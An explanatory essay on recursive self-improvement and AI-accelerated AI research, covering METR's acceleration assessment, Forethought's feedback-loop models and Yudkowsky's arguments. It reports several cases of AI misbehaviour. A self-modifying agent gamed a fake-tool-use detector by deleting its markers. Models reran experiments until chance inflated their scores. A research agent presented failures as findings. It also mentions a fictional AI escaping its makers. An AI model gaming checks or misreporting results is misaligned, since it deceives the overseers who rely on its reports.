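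The language model inside the agent did not change, and neither did the tests or the rules for choosing which versions to modify further. Most of the agent's ability came from that model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the same kind of problem. The comparison is rough, but replacing the model seems to have helped more than the 80 rounds of rewriting the program around it.

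One incident shows why designers protect the tests. The researchers tried to use the system to stop agents from pretending they had run a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector looked for.

#### Later systems

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several later systems. AIDE2, from the company Weco, has an inner loop that runs experiments and an outer loop that changes the inner loop's tools and instructions, keeping the changes that do better on separate benchmarks. An AI can thus rewrite a part that would once have been fixed, but a procedure above it still determines what counts as better. In another project, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, and the agents beat the project's human baseline.

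OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text learns to follow instructions and solve problems. According to The Decoder, Sol did this by itself after a fairly vague request. Sol's work saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks.

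This is the closest case to a machine making another machine, but Good's argument depends on a machine designing something better than itself, and Luna is less capable than Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in that family reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

### From set tasks to open research

AI agents do best when someone gives them a well-defined problem and a way to check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks of this kind on which agents have outperformed human experts, such as using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

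Results in ordinary research work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes how much success depended on the task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

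These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents could do. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In OpenAI's September figures, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents can also design good experiments if someone else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' score with less than half as much computing. There were few tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

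#### Rediscovering a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method. Epoch AI chose a method from a recent paper that two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one.

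Neither model's method came close to the human invention. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human invention's gain, but it made training slower. Correcting for time reduced this to 15 percent, which apparently came from methods Sol had copied. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both noted in their records that this would inflate the results.

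The group also tried newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the method, but still fell short of the original. The difficulty therefore lies in making the idea work as well as in having it.

#### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues set an agent a harder task, with no score to raise. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

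The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering. Most of its mistakes were in judgement. It tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and reported the failures as if they were findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised its approach, it added caveats instead of trying another, and it finished with more than half the budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

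Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, but the faults were severe enough that this probably didn't decide the result. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the experiments are better evidence of what AI lacked in mid-2026 than of how long the gaps will last.

### Is progress speeding up?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Import AI (2026) lists the longest horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. The longest horizon grew eight- to tenfold a year from 2022 to 2025.

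Growth at a steady rate doesn't show that AI has contributed, because companies were spending more on people and chips every year. If AI is contributing, the growth rate should rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The most detailed evidence for such a rise comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small team studied the company's internal test results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises what they found:

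- Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
- Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up was between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4.
- METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

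The published figures also can't show whether progress has accelerated lastingly or only jumped once, and a single jump doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

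A doubled pace is also compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. Suppose progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Each improvement by people then leads to a total of 0.8 further improvements, which means the multiplication factor k is about 0.44. This loop would amplify human research and then level off. But the pace would also pass through double if k were rising towards 1 and beyond, so one measurement isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

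#### From double the progress to ten times the labour

AI may have sped up the researchers far more than it has sped up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
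2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the pace, the increase in labour must by now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff put the effect at about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, warns that if the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation depends heavily on the assumption that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. If it grew faster, researchers needed less help from AI to produce the same result.

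She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither threshold requires a machine that does research without people. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considers it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of Google's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

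### Three feedback loops

An AI that took over all of this research could improve itself by several routes, and they differ mainly in how long each round takes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in the Forethought essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and the programs around a model | Training runs and experiments, but no new factories |
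| Chip technology | The design of chips, so that each one does more | Factories have to make the new design |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through more factories, robots and power stations | Construction, mining and energy |

The software loop could begin first because it can run on existing chips. According to the essay, the other two loops will probably follow more slowly but could continue after the software loop runs out of improvements. Together, the three loops could support much more growth than software alone.

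In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025), also at Forethought, define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The software loop accelerates if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

If r is 1.5 and AI does all the research, doubling research effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Each round then multiplies research effort by more than the last. If r is 0.7, the doubling makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows. In Ord's equation for ideas that get harder to find, r is λ divided by β, so r is above 1 when λ is greater than β.

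The evidence from past progress is mixed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision, but only about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI research that AI has fully automated, Forethought estimates r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That makes acceleration slightly more likely than not at first, but r would fall as good ideas ran out, and the estimates are based on research done by people, not AI.

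### Computing for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. If a million AI researchers had to share the computing power of a thousand human researchers, they could test very few of their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this equation for the two inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45

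A tenfold rise in labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while a tenfold rise in both labour and computing makes it ten times as fast. A company whose researchers get much more done therefore has a strong reason to give them more computing. Taking this into account, Tadepalli argues that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training didn't explain the acceleration, but his objection still applies because running experiments is a different use of computing from training the final model.

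The same equation implies that the software loop is harder to sustain without more chips. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.4 times whenever labour and computing for experiments both double. If only labour doubles, efficiency doubles just 0.55 × 1.4, or about 0.8, times. Because this is below 1, the loop slows down instead of accelerating. On this equation, for the loop to accelerate on existing chips, r (measured with both inputs growing) would have to be above 1.8.

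There are two good replies. More efficient software lets the same chips test more ideas, and better researchers waste fewer experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Sherburn's tests. But results from small experiments don't always hold for large models, and the largest models keep growing. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated in 2025 how well labour can replace computing. In their basic model the two were good substitutes, but once they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, extra labour could hardly replace computing at all.

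OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's computing had also grown a great deal since 2025, so its data don't settle how much AI agents contributed. OpenAI expects computing to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

A shortage of computing power for experiments wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. The supply of chips would limit the software loop, so growth would depend more on the slower loops.

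### What Yudkowsky says now

Yudkowsky's warning about AI no longer depends much on recursive self-improvement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, mainly argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is about what such a machine would do, so it applies whether the machine improved itself or people built it through ordinary research and larger training runs.

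Yudkowsky had been moving in this direction for years. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that AI wouldn't stop at the human level. His example was AlphaZero, which, like AlphaGo Zero, never rewrote its own learning method. Modern language models are another reason for the change of emphasis, because they came from training on a huge scale rather than from a small program that redesigned itself.

Self-improvement still plays a part in the book. In its fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and gains power over people well before it becomes a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a policy that covers chips and also has governments stop research into more efficient AI algorithms, because these would let someone build a dangerous machine with less hardware.

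So his case for danger could hold even if the returns on self-improvement turned out to be poor. But the book also can't count as new evidence that the returns are good. His main arguments for good returns are still the ones he made in 2008 and 2013 about evolution, brains and reinvestment.

### The definition, part by part

| Part of the definition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A machine works on improving machine intelligence | Met. Agents write code, run experiments and help to train other models. |
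| The machine improves its own cognitive powers | Partly met. Gains reach successors through training, while people choose most of the goals and tests. |
| Improvements help to produce further improvements | Probably met at Anthropic, though most of the evidence is confidential. |
| The returns are fast | Uncertain. Progress may have doubled in speed, but people and extra computing account for an unknown share. |
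| The returns are consistent over an extended period | Not met. The faster progress has lasted about a year at most. |
| The process sustains itself, with k above 1 | Nobody can measure this yet. |

The last row is the hardest to fill in because people, chips and models have all been changing at once. Sherburn's results show that the answer also depends on the choice of measure. If skill at designing experiments is measured by how much computing the models save, the best models' skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores on the same tasks show no change in the trend.

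A better test would change the model and keep everything else the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Researchers had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a training program, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. One comparison can't show whether the returns are rising or falling. METR could begin to find out by repeating the test with each new generation of models, on tasks that leave enough room for improvement, and checking whether each generation helps more in building its successor than the previous one did.
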